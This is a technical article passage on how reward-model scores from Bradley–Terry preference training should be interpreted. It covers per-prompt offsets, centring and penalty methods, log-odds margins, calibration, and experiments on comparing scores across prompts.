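In each of these projects, the researchers shifted all scores by the same amount, which can't correct offsets that differ between prompts. If the demonstration for prompt 1 scored 3.0 and the one for prompt 2 scored −5.5, their mean would be −1.25, so the researchers would add 1.25 to every score. The demonstrations would then score 4.25 and −4.25, which are still 8.5 apart.

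| Response | Raw score | Score after the shift | Margin over the demonstration for the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.25 | −1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.25 | −2.0 |
| C | −3.0 | −1.75 | 2.5 |
| D | −5.0 | −3.75 | 0.5 |

The sign of the shifted score is misleading in all four rows. A and B are above zero although they score below the demonstration for their prompt. C is below zero although the model predicts that 92% of people would prefer it to the demonstration. Making the demonstrations average zero sets only one condition on all the offsets together. Developers could raise every score for one prompt by five points and lower every score for the other by five, and the demonstrations would still average zero.

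Averages over many prompts are more reliable than single scores. A policy that wrote A and C would have a mean shifted score of 0.75, which is also the mean of its two margins over the demonstrations, −1.0 and 2.5. The offsets cancel as long as developers compute the zero and the policy's mean on the same prompts. Offsets also do little harm during policy training, because the policy selects only among responses to a given prompt.

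A zero for each prompt requires a reference for each prompt. Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, describe such a method, which they used to train a Chinese chat assistant. They generated one reference response to each prompt in advance and subtracted its score from the score of every response the policy wrote:

[r(x, y) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_ref) + c(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)

Subtracting the score of a reference response cancels the offset exactly. A result above zero means that the reward model predicts most people would prefer the response to the reference. Hou and colleagues used this method because scores varied so much between tasks that a high score did not reliably indicate a good response. At the start of training, the policy's responses were similar to the references, so its rewards began near zero, and the team needed no other reward normalisation.

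The meaning of this zero depends on the reference response. If the reference response to the poisoning request is a set of instructions, a clearer set will score above zero. Subtraction also removes any information in how high or low a prompt's responses generally score. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found that when reward models selected responses from a pool covering many prompts, subtracting each prompt's average reference score lowered the quality of the selected responses.

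### Penalties that hold scores near zero

Developers can also deal with the offsets during training by adding a loss term that penalises scores far from zero. Eisenstein and colleagues needed such a term because they combined several reward models into an ensemble, hoping the models would make different mistakes.

Suppose that three reward models score A and B at 2 and 1, at 7 and 8, and at 12 and 11. Two of the three score A higher, but the median score is 7 for A and 8 for B, so an ensemble that uses the median ranks B higher. Its ranking comes entirely from the model with the middle offset, and an ensemble that uses the minimum would take its ranking from the model with the lowest. The mean avoids this problem because averaging combines the three offsets into one that A and B share. It gives A 7.0 and B 6.7. In the experiments, the mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum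 did worse than the alternatives.

The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues chose is

η × (r_chosen + r_rejected)²

where η is a small positive weight. (Their printed formula adds this term to a quantity that training maximises, which would reward large sums. The surrounding text makes clear that they meant the opposite.) Write m for the margin and s for the sum of the two scores. The full loss for a pair is then

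log(1 + exp(−m)) + η × s²

The first term depends only on the margin and the second only on the sum, so a flexible enough model can bring the sum to zero without changing the margin. A and B would score 0.5 and −0.5, and C and D would score 1.0 and −1.0. If a prompt has more than two responses and training uses every pair, the penalty for given margins is lowest when the average score is zero.

Many solutions fit the comparisons equally well, and the penalty selects the one that centres each prompt's training responses on zero. The penalty adds no information about quality, because swapping the chosen and rejected responses doesn't change the sum of their scores. For both the Canberra and dog prompts, a perfectly centred model would give the better response 0.5 and the worse one −0.5. A correct one-word answer would therefore get a negative score, and the clearer poisoning instructions would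 get a positive one. If some differences in score level between prompts happened to reflect quality, a strong penalty would erase those too.

TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models on preferences and rewards, includes this penalty as an option. In the April 2025 documentation, the option is off by default and the recommended weight is 0.01. At that weight, the penalty would be 0.09 for the original scores of A and B (sum 3.0) and 0.64 for those of C and D (sum −8.0), about five times that pair's preference loss. A common alternative, also mentioned in the documentation, is to calculate the model's average score and subtract it afterwards. Both methods can give scores with a mean of zero, but subtraction shifts the scores for every prompt by the same amount, while the penalty acts on each pair.

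Hou and colleagues used a different penalty, r_chosen² + r_rejected², after they saw the distribution of scores fluctuate widely during reward model training. They describe it as imposing a Gaussian prior with a mean of zero, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve centered on zero. The penalty equals (s² + m²)/2, where s is the sum of the two scores and m is the margin between them, so it pulls both the sum and the margin toward zero.

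With an illustrative penalty weight of 0.01, the best margin for a pair that divides raters 73 to 27 falls only from 1.0 to 0.95. The effect is much larger when all raters agree. In that case, the loss without the penalty keeps falling as the margin grows, but adding the penalty makes the best margin about 3.4. This penalty therefore changes the preference probabilities the model learns, whereas the penalty on the squared sum in principle does not.

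Experiments with the two penalties have had opposite results. *BaseReward* tested the squared-sum penalty with coefficients from 0 to 0.1. Performance on reward-model benchmarks generally declined as the coefficient increased, and the paper's recipe leaves the penalty out. The algebra above predicts no such decline, but it assumes that a model can shift the level of a prompt's scores independently of the margins between them. A real network has to do both with the same weights.

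In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a benefit from penalising the squares of the individual scores. They trained on mathematical web text without human labels, treating a passage's true continuation as the chosen response and continuations from other passages as rejected ones. With the penalty, the accuracy gain on RewardBench 2 rose from 6.4 to 7.7 points, although the peak gains on separate groups of questions were slightly lower.

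The difference was greater when the reward model had to pick the best of up to 32 answers to a school mathematics problem. The penalty raised the best improvement from 2.8 points to more than 5. Without it, accuracy peaked with only a few answers to choose from, then eventually fell below that of random selection.

Fan and colleagues justify the penalty partly by the free prompt offsets, but these can't explain the improvement. Both tests compare responses to the same prompt, so adding any offset would leave the results unchanged. The smaller margins are a more likely cause, and the researchers suspect that the penalty prevented spuriously high scores. *BaseReward*'s benchmarks also compare responses to the same prompt. Such comparisons can show whether a penalty helps or harms the ranking a model learns, but not whether zero is in a useful place.

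## What a difference of one point means

Subtracting one score from another removes the arbitrary zero, so comparisons do constrain the margin between two responses to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this margin has an exact meaning. It is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first response:

r_A − r_B = log[P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)]

Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

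| Margin | Odds | Implied preference | Margin if the preference were one percentage point lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | −0.04 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88.1% | 1.91 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95.3% | 2.80 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 4.08 |

The last column shows why large margins are hard to estimate precisely. A drop from 50% to 49% changes the margin by 0.04, while a drop from 99.3% to 98.3% changes it by 0.92. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, found the same problem when they bounded the error of learned margins, and concluded that raters should compare responses of fairly similar quality.

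Even when the log-odds are right, they measure how much raters agree, which can differ from how much better one response is. Suppose two explanations of a tax rule are identical except for a spelling mistake, and 95 of 100 people prefer the clean one, giving a margin of about 2.9. Now suppose only one of two other explanations mentions a costly penalty, but many raters miss this and only 60 of 100 prefer the one that mentions it. That margin is about 0.4, although the penalty matters far more than the spelling mistake to someone filing a tax return.

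The log-odds reading is also exact only if raters share one underlying ranking, their errors follow a particular curve with a fixed spread, and training finds the best-fitting margins. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls the Bradley–Terry model a "local approximation" to a complex feedback process.

### Raters' inconsistency sets the unit

Sun and colleagues set out what the Bradley–Terry formula assumes about raters. Every response has a true utility, a single fixed number. Each rater perceives this utility plus a personal error, and picks the response that looks better. The formula follows if the difference between a rater's errors on two responses has a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution.

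The word "standard" fixes the spread of the errors, and real raters may be more or less consistent than that. Write u_A and u_B for the true utilities and b for the spread. The probability becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)/b))

The data contain only choices, so training can recover only the ratio (u_A − u_B)/b, where b is the size of the raters' typical error. Sun and colleagues note that b can be absorbed into the utilities. A difference of one point on the reward model's scale therefore corresponds to a utility difference of b.

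If two responses have a true quality gap of 1 and b = 1, raters choose the better one 73.1% of the time and the fitted margin is 1.0. For the same two responses, more careful raters (b = 0.5) choose the better one 88.1% of the time, which gives a margin of 2.0, and careless raters (b = 2) choose it 62.2% of the time, which gives a margin of 0.5. If a company replaces casual raters with trained specialists and its margins double, this may show only that the specialists are more consistent.

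Sun and colleagues calculate how rater consistency and quality gaps together affect labeling accuracy. They describe raters by an ability β, which is 1/b in the notation above, and assume that the utilities of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Raters label about 67.5% of pairs correctly if β × σ is 1, and about 77.8% if it is 2. Only the product matters, so doubling the raters' ability has the same effect on the labels as doubling the spread of quality among the responses, and one cannot tell from the labels alone which happened.

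The formula also assumes the same spread of errors for every prompt. Raters probably agree more about which of two sums is correct than about which of two poems is better. A flexible reward model could still learn the right log-odds for both kinds of prompt, but one point would then stand for a smaller quality gap in arithmetic than in poetry.

Margins give an interval scale only if the logistic curve is the right one. If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's model, which can give different ratios between gaps. Suppose that 73.1% of people prefer one response to its rival, and 99.3% prefer another response to its own rival. The second gap is five times the first on the logistic curve, but about four times the first on the normal curve.

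In principle, enough votes could show which curve is right. If 73.1% of voters prefer A to B and 73.1% prefer B to C, the logistic curve predicts that 88.1% prefer A to C, and the normal curve predicts 89.1%. Telling these predictions apart would take roughly four thousand votes between A and C. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models, has data on roughly this scale. Sun and colleagues cite a Chatbot Arena dataset of 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, more than 26,000 per model on average. In reward-model training, however, a response typically appears in only one comparison.

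### How training inflates margins

Having one vote per pair also removes the disagreement between raters that keeps margins finite. A large network may be able to order every training pair as its one rater did, and then no finite set of margins is the best fit, because larger margins would always fit better.

The running example shows why. Suppose that the data consist of one vote for A over B and one for C over D, and multiply all four scores by the same factor:

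| Factor | A over B | C over D | Average loss | Implied preference for A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.220 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.073 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0.003 | 99.3% |

When the model orders every training pair correctly, multiplying its scores by a larger factor always lowers the loss without changing any ranking. If the data also contain a pair that the model orders wrongly by one point, the loss on that pair grows almost in proportion to the factor, and the best factor in this example is about 0.76. The scale therefore has a finite best value only if the model can't fit all its training pairs. If it can fit them all, the size of its margins depends on when training stops and on anything that keeps the weights small. Training usually makes only one pass through the data, which also limits how far the scale grows.

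In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this result and then observed the growth in practice. They trained on datasets in which raters recorded how strongly they preferred a response, on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. Their method learns thresholds that divide the range of possible margins into these levels. They proved that if a model places every training pair between the correct thresholds, multiplying all scores and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss. The argument also applies to the plain Bradley–Terry loss, which in effect has one threshold, fixed at zero.

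Afsharrad and colleagues trained a Llama model with and without a penalty on the squares of the thresholds. Without the penalty, scores for chosen responses kept rising and scores for rejected responses kept falling throughout training, and the scores spread even further apart on held-out data. With the penalty, the scores stabilized, at about 0 to 2 for chosen responses in the held-out data and about −1 to −2 for rejected ones. The penalty applied only to the thresholds, but it also stabilized the scores because the loss links them to the thresholds. A heavier penalty gave slightly smaller scores, so the meaning of a one-point difference depended partly on the penalty the developer chose.

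Other training methods set the scale of the scores more explicitly. According to Afsharrad and colleagues, the developers of Llama 2 tried subtracting a fixed amount from the margin inside the loss, up to 3 points for pairs that raters marked "significantly better". The model must then score such a pair 3 points apart just to reach the loss that ordinary training assigns to a tie. Another method replaces each vote with a probability, such as 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest. This keeps the margin from growing indefinitely, because the loss is lowest at a finite margin (2.9 points for 95%, 0.6 for 65%). But the developers picked those probabilities themselves, so the margins no longer estimate how often people choose each response.

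Afsharrad and colleagues also measured how large a plain Bradley–Terry model's margins are when it is wrong. The model, trained on the HelpSteer2 dataset, misordered 433 pairs in RewardBench. On these pairs, it scored the worse response 3.8 points higher on average and as much as 20 points higher. If score differences are read as log-odds, a 20-point lead means that about one person in 485 million would disagree. Even a few errors of that size rule out the log-odds reading for this model on this test.

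Their own model made 282 errors, with an average margin of 0.5 and none above 2.5. The researchers describe this as an 87% reduction in error severity and as better calibration. The model did make fewer errors, but the 87% figure compares raw points from two models with different units. Dividing all the plain model's scores by eight would reduce its average error margin to about 0.5 without correcting any errors. A fair comparison would first express each model's errors relative to the size of its correct margins.

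### Raters who want different things

The log-odds reading also assumes that raters differ only by random errors around utilities they all share. A 73% preference for A could mean that 73 of 100 people always prefer A and the other 27 always prefer B, or that each person picks A about 73% of the time. The margin is 1.0 in both cases, so you can't tell from it whether people want different things or just choose inconsistently.

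When people really do want different things, pooling their votes can change even the order of the responses. Suppose that 60% of users belong to group 1 and 40% to group 2, and that three responses to one prompt would benefit them as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to group 1 (60%) | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Benefit to group 2 (40%) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Average benefit | 6.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
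| Share of votes won, added over both rivals | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Each rater votes for whichever response benefits them more. Response A has by far the highest average benefit and wins 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C, while B wins every vote against C. Yet if raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. These scores rank B first and imply that 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do.

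The training updates to the scores cancel out only when the model predicts as many wins for each response as it actually had. A response with a higher score always has more predicted wins, because it has a better chance against every shared rival and more than a 50% chance against the lower-scored response. The scores must therefore rank the responses by their total wins, which voting theorists call the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the general result for any "hidden context" that affects raters' choices but that the reward model never sees.

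The Borda count depends on which comparisons the developers collect. If raters had compared only A and B, A would have scored 0.4 points higher than B. Adding the comparisons with C reversed the order, although nobody changed their mind about A and B. In real training data, raters may never compare two responses to a prompt with a third, but comparisons elsewhere in the data can have the same effect because the network has to give similar responses similar scores.

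Some patterns of preference don't fit any set of scores. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so the margin between any two is zero and the predicted preference is 50%, even though the actual split is two to one.

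### Do margins match people's choices?

Developers can measure whether these problems matter in a particular model. A reward model is calibrated if the preference probabilities implied by its margins match how often people make those choices. For example, raters should choose the higher-scored response in about 73% of pairs with a margin near 1.0. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they group predictions of similar probability, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model predicts 90% for 100 pairs and is right on 80 of them, that group's gap is 0.10.

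*RewardUQ* (2026) measured calibration error for reward models built on two small Qwen3 models and trained on about 62,000 pairs. On RewardBench, the error was below 0.1 for every method tested. That is a modest standard, because if the error at a margin of 1.0 were 10 percentage points, the true preference could be anywhere from 63% to 83%, which corresponds to margins of 0.5 to 1.6. The researchers had also kept only settings with a calibration error of no more than 0.05 on their validation data. The result therefore shows that developers can train a reasonably calibrated reward model if they select for calibration, but not that most reward models are calibrated.

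A model can also have a low calibration error while predicting preferences poorly. *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both directions, A against B and B against A. A model that gave every response the same score would predict 50% each time, and the observed rate would be exactly 50%, so its calibration error would be zero. The smaller models' predictions in *RewardUQ* did cluster around 50%, and their more certain predictions tended to be slightly overconfident. Calibration therefore needs to be read together with accuracy.

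*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) examines how calibration relates to accuracy in the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt has four responses, one of them correct, and the researchers converted the four scores into a probability that each response was the correct one. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for spotting off-topic answers and for safety, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that a small slip can ruin an answer in mathematics, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness there.

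The formula in Thies and colleagues' appendix divides each response's raw score by the sum of all four. Bradley–Terry scores should be exponentiated first, as Ziegler and colleagues did for their four-way choices. With raw scores, the result depends on the arbitrary zero point. For two responses, scores of 2 and 1 would give the higher-scoring response a probability of 67%, but subtracting 4 from both scores would give it 40%. Thies and colleagues mention taking exponentials elsewhere, so the formula may only be shorthand. If their code used raw scores, the reported correlations would mean little.

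A benchmark with one correct answer per prompt is also an imperfect test of the log-odds reading, because it measures how often the model is right, whereas the margin is supposed to predict what share of people prefer a response. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) raises this problem for models that classify images or judge whether one sentence follows from another. If people split almost evenly over an answer, a model that is highly confident in the majority answer is badly calibrated, even though the benchmark counts it as correct. The study used datasets with about 51 human labels per image and 100 per pair of sentences. Testing the log-odds reading properly would take a similar number of votes on each pair of responses.

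### Repairing the unit with a fitted slope

If margins are too large by a constant factor, the repair is simple. Developers collect new comparisons that played no part in training and find the number T that makes the following formula fit them best:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)/T))

Temperature scaling divides the score margin by a number T before the logistic formula converts it to a win probability. Suppose that responses with a three-point lead win only 82% of new comparisons, where the unscaled formula predicts 95%. A win rate of 82% corresponds to a margin of 1.5, so T is 2. A one-point margin then means a 62% chance of winning instead of 73%. The formula needs no added constant, because swapping the two responses has to change the win probability from p to 1 − p.

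The correction can be large. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators, which decide whether a text breaks the rules. All the general-purpose models were substantially overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. At a temperature of 9.0, log-odds of 9 correspond to a probability of 73% instead of near-certainty. Fitting the temperature reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. These models were not reward models, but temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant in both cases.

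Dividing every margin by the same positive temperature changes neither the ranking of responses nor the ranking of pairs by confidence. If a model's margin is larger on a close call than on an obvious one, it will still be larger after the division. A single temperature also can't correct a model that is overconfident about mathematics and underconfident about poetry.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested a more flexible fix. They froze three reward models that had all used raters' strength labels in some way during training, then fitted thresholds to turn their margins into the seven levels of preference strength. The best of the three predicted the exact level for 29.2% of its training pairs but only 16.1% of new pairs, barely more than the 14.3% expected from random guessing. A model that learned the thresholds and the scores together reached 29.7% on the new pairs. For the three frozen models,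 the size of the margin carried little information about how strongly people preferred a response, and fitting thresholds afterwards couldn't add that information.

A fitted temperature may also stop working when the comparisons change. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about language models that label preferences in place of people. Calibration on one set of comparisons only guarantees that the predictions are right on average over that set. Suppose a judge predicts 70% for many pairs, and the true preference is 90% on half of them and 50% on the other half. The judge is perfectly calibrated, but if developers then select mainly pairs of the second kind, its predictions will be about 20 percentage points too high. The same can happen to a reward model when the policy starts writing responses unlike those used to fit T.

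### When only the order has to be right

Sun and colleagues argue that developers can often ignore the probabilities implied by score differences, because they want a reward model to help them find good responses. They call a reward model order consistent if its score rises whenever true utility rises. The response with the highest score is then also the best one, even if every implied probability is wrong. They compare reward models to neural network classifiers, which people widely use for their accuracy even though their probabilities are often overconfident.

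The argument removes two of the three assumptions. Raters' errors don't have to follow a logistic curve, as long as raters are more likely to choose correctly when the true quality gap is larger, which holds for both the logistic and the normal curve. It also doesn't matter that margins grow during training, because multiplying all scores by a positive number preserves their order. But the argument still requires raters to share a ranking. In the example with two groups of users, the fitted model ranked B above A, which was wrong by both majority vote and average benefit. When preferences are cyclic, there is no correct order.

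Sun and colleagues also prove that a model will usually agree with the true order if it agrees closely enough with the labels. The conditions are very demanding for realistic preference data. If each of the theorem's three error allowances is set to 5%, the model has to agree with 99.75% of the labels, and raters have to be right at least 97.3% of the time on 95% of pairs. The theorem then guarantees the correct order for only 70% of pairs. The reward models that Huang and colleagues trained agreed with 63 to 69% of labels. The case for caring only about order therefore rests more on the simple argument about the best response than on this theorem.

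Afsharrad and colleagues' tests with corrupted labels support that argument. They randomly moved every strength label in the training data up or down by one level, which changes how strong a preference looks but never reverses it. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels, so a model can learn the order well from labels with the wrong strengths. When they replaced every label with a random one, which destroys the order too, accuracy fell to 53.2%.

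If only the order matters, developers don't need the Bradley–Terry loss either. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict, from one response at a time, whether that response won its comparison. The score is the classifier's log-odds that the response beats a randomly chosen opponent, while a Bradley–Terry margin gives the log-odds that it beats one particular response. A point can therefore mean different things in two reward models that learned the same order from the same votes.

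The order of the scores is enough for choosing the best of several responses to a prompt, or for keeping the top quarter. Sun and colleagues also include contextual bandits, in which a system picks one action for each situation. In all of these, any change to the scores that preserves their order leads to the same choice.

The argument doesn't extend to averages. Suppose one policy's responses always score 1.0, while another's score 0 half the time and 1.8 the other half. The first policy has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.9. Replacing each score r with exp(r) keeps every response in the same order, but the averages become 2.7 and 3.5, and the second policy now looks better. Order alone is also not enough to tell what share of people would prefer a response, or to add scores to some other quantity, as policy training does when it subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy.

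## Comparing scores across different prompts

Developers compare scores across prompts when they average scores over many prompts or keep the best-scoring tenth of a dataset. Pairwise training provides no basis for this comparison, because adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt doesn't change the training loss. By this argument, when two responses answer different prompts, the higher score is not evidence of the better response.

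In the running example, adding 10 to both scores for prompt 2 moves C from five points below A to five points above it, but doesn't change any of the model's predictions about the training pairs.

On the model card for *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward* (2024), which led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024, NVIDIA says that a higher score means higher quality when two responses answer the same prompt, but warns that "the same cannot be said" for responses to different prompts. The argument that Bradley–Terry training leaves the level of a prompt's scores undetermined doesn't fully apply to this model, because NVIDIA combined that training with regression on ratings, which can constrain the level. NVIDIA also describes a script that rounds the model's scores to whole numbers from 0 to 4 and uses them to label conversations for another training method. These labels are useful only if a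 3 on one prompt means roughly the same as a 3 on another.

### Why the offsets might still carry information

Offsets that the comparisons leave free can still carry information, because the same network scores every prompt.

Suppose raters consistently prefer responses without factual errors, and the model learns to deduct two points for each error. If both responses to one prompt are free of errors and both responses to another contain two, the model will score the second pair about four points lower, although no rater compared responses across the two prompts. Adding four points to every response to the second prompt would remove this difference without changing the loss, but the network would have to learn that offset separately, and training does not reward it for doing so.

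The same mechanism can make scores differ between prompts for reasons other than quality. If raters tend to prefer longer responses, a model may learn to score longer responses higher. Answers to a question about the capital of Australia would then all get low scores, because good answers to it are short. Whether the level of a prompt's scores depends more on quality or on such side effects is an empirical question.

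### A test on pooled responses

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed *Poolwise* to test whether reward scores can be compared across prompts. Their main test uses 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with four responses per prompt, in which one annotator rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. A reward model scored all 1,512 responses, and they kept the 454 with the highest scores (30%), regardless of prompt. They then measured the mean human rating of the responses they kept.

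They then repeated the selection after centring the scores. For each prompt, two small language models wrote twelve other responses, and the researchers subtracted the mean score of those twelve from the score of each response in the pool. This preserves the order of responses to the same prompt but largely removes differences in score level between prompts. If those differences were noise, centring should improve the selection.

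It made the selection worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Picking responses at random would give a mean rating of 2.83, and sorting them by the human ratings would give 3.73.

| Reward model | Trained on | Mean rating, raw scores | Mean rating, centred scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | pairs | 3.27 | 2.94 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | pairs | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Tulu 3 | pairs | 3.20 | 3.06 |
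| ArmoRM | ratings | 3.33 | 3.20 |
| URM | ratings | 3.28 | 3.13 |
| DPA | ratings | 3.31 | 3.25 |

Only the first three models are direct evidence on the argument about pairwise training, because the others were trained with ratings, which constrain the level of the score. But those three selected nearly as well as the others, and centring hurt two of them more than it hurt any other model.

Centred scores, which leave out the levels, also beat random selection, because a response that scores far above its rivals on the same prompt is more likely to be good. Beating random selection is therefore weak evidence that the levels are informative, and the share of the gain that disappears without them is better evidence. With Skywork V2, raw scores gained 0.45 points over random selection and centred scores gained 0.11, so about three-quarters of the gain depended on the levels. With Tulu 3, about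 40% of the gain did. Tulu 3 is the cleanest case of the six because its developers trained it on pairs and used neither HelpSteer nor its successor, HelpSteer2.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trace the loss to the responses that centring swapped. With Skywork V2, it replaced half of the selected responses. The ones that left had a mean rating of 3.31 and the ones that came in had 2.65, so the overall change was

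0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33

Many of the newly selected responses were the best responses to prompts that no response had answered well. Depending on the model, 28 to 91 more of the 454 selected responses came from the third of prompts with the lowest-rated responses.

The researchers also selected responses by each prompt's level alone, ignoring how the individual responses scored. This gave mean ratings of 3.02 to 3.15. For the two Skywork models, selecting by level gave better responses (3.05 and 3.15) than selecting by centred score (about 2.94 for both), even though pairwise training does not determine the level.

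The levels were still far from ideal. If someone who knew the ratings chose how many responses to take from each prompt, but had to take them in Skywork V2's order, the mean rating would rise from 3.27 to 3.70. Correcting the order within prompts as well would add only another 0.04. All six models showed the same pattern, so nearly all the remaining room for improvement lay in comparing prompts. No reward model could achieve all of that improvement, because this ideal selection also benefits from the chance errors of a single annotator.

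The loss from centring appeared at every selection rate from 10 to 70%. It also appeared on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses followed instructions such as a word limit. Centring lowered the pass rate of selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. The effect was weaker for summaries of news articles. With centring, the selected summaries contained less of the important content for five of the six models, but the difference was statistically clear for only four. The sixth model, ArmoRM, selected very slightly better summaries.

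The evidence that centring lowers the result is stronger than the evidence for how much, because the size of the drop depends on the reference responses. The twelve references were two to three times longer than the responses in the pool, so subtracting their scores may also have added errors. When a third small model, Phi-3.5-mini, wrote the references, the drop for Skywork V2 was 0.26 instead of 0.33, and the drop for DPA was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Subtracting the average score of the other three responses in the pool lowered the result by 0.14 to 0.21 points across the six models.

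### How much of the level is about quality

Raw scores can be useful for sorting a pool even if they differ between prompts for bad reasons. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share of score variation that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. This share would be zero if every prompt had the same average score.

On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for a share of 0.34 to 0.64 of the variation in each of the six reward models' scores. For human ratings of the same responses, the share was −0.01 (the estimate can fall slightly below zero when the true share is zero), so average ratings hardly differed from prompt to prompt beyond chance. On HelpSteer, where some prompts did have better responses than others, the share was 0.26 for human ratings and between 0.45 and 0.65 for all eighteen scoring models tested.

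These gaps probably overstate the problem somewhat. Random errors in ratings lower the human share, and adjusting for them raises HelpSteer's to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the assumed reliability of a single annotator. On HelpSteer2, raters judged the two responses to a prompt one after the other. They may have graded the second partly by contrast with the first, which would hide real differences in quality between prompts. This effect can't be separated from other differences between the datasets, such as who wrote the responses.

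A further experiment suggests where the excess variation comes from. The researchers replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond" and scored the same responses again. Responses that had originally answered the same prompt still got similar scores, which means that much of a prompt's mean score comes from things its responses have in common, perhaps topic or format. But the mean score stopped tracking the quality of the responses. On HelpSteer, its correlation with the mean rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the model, to between −0.03 and 0.15.

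Prompt length is one feature that affects average scores without a matching difference in response quality. In a test of seventeen models on the single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2, split at the median length, every model gave lower average scores to responses in the longer half, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings of the two halves differed by only 0.05 points, which could be chance. For ten of the models, the difference was clearly larger than the human one.

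Such shifts matter when somebody applies a cut-off chosen on one set of prompts to another set. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose the cut-off that kept the highest-scoring 30% of responses on half of the HelpSteer prompts. The same cut-off kept 26 to 35% on the other half, but 46 to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models.

The cut-off didn't necessarily let in worse responses. For Skywork V2, the responses kept on HelpSteer2 had mean ratings of 3.32 to 3.34, no lower than those kept on HelpSteer. Perhaps more of HelpSteer2's responses were good. But different people rated the two datasets by different procedures, so the ratings aren't strictly comparable. The result does show that a raw score doesn't correspond to a fixed percentile.

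Scoring language models on different prompts can also change their ranking. In a simulated leaderboard, the researchers gave five language models unequal sets of prompts in 20 different ways and ranked them by mean score. With some reward models, the ranking always matched the one from scoring every language model on every prompt, but with DPA it differed in 12 of the 20 cases.

Sorting by raw score also selects some responses that people rated lower than the other response to the same prompt. This was true of between 21 and 27% of the HelpSteer2 responses selected using the six models. When the researchers subtracted the other response's score, the share fell to between 10 and 18%. Sorting by raw score may still suit somebody who wants good responses in general, but it would not suit somebody who wants the better response to each prompt.

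### Training the level directly

If the comparisons leave the level free, developers could train it with ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether this improves selection by splitting an ordinary regression loss into two parts. For the responses to one prompt, the mean squared difference between scores and ratings equals

(spread of the errors around their mean) + (mean score − mean rating)²

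Suppose the ratings are 4 and 2, and the model's scores are 1 and −1. The margin between the scores is correct, so the first part is 0. Both scores are three points too low, so the second part is 9. Training on the first part alone leaves the prompt offset unconstrained, as the Bradley–Terry loss does.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion weights on 5,239 prompts in three ways. One version used the correct mean rating for each prompt, another used the mean rating of some other prompt, and the last dropped the second part of the loss. Everything else was the same, and they trained each version five times from different random starting points. On 1,123 new prompts, the averages were as follows:

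| Target for a prompt's mean score | Within-prompt accuracy | Mean rating of the selected 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mean rating | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Another prompt's mean rating | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| None | 76.1% | 3.226 |

The version without a target was the most accurate within prompts, but the responses it selected were rated 0.118 points lower than those selected by the version with correct targets. Models with 0.6 billion weights showed the same pattern, with a difference of 0.095. The accuracy differences are small, but a developer who chose by accuracy alone, as most benchmarks encourage, would have picked the wrong model for this task. All versions did much better than random selection, which gave 2.85.

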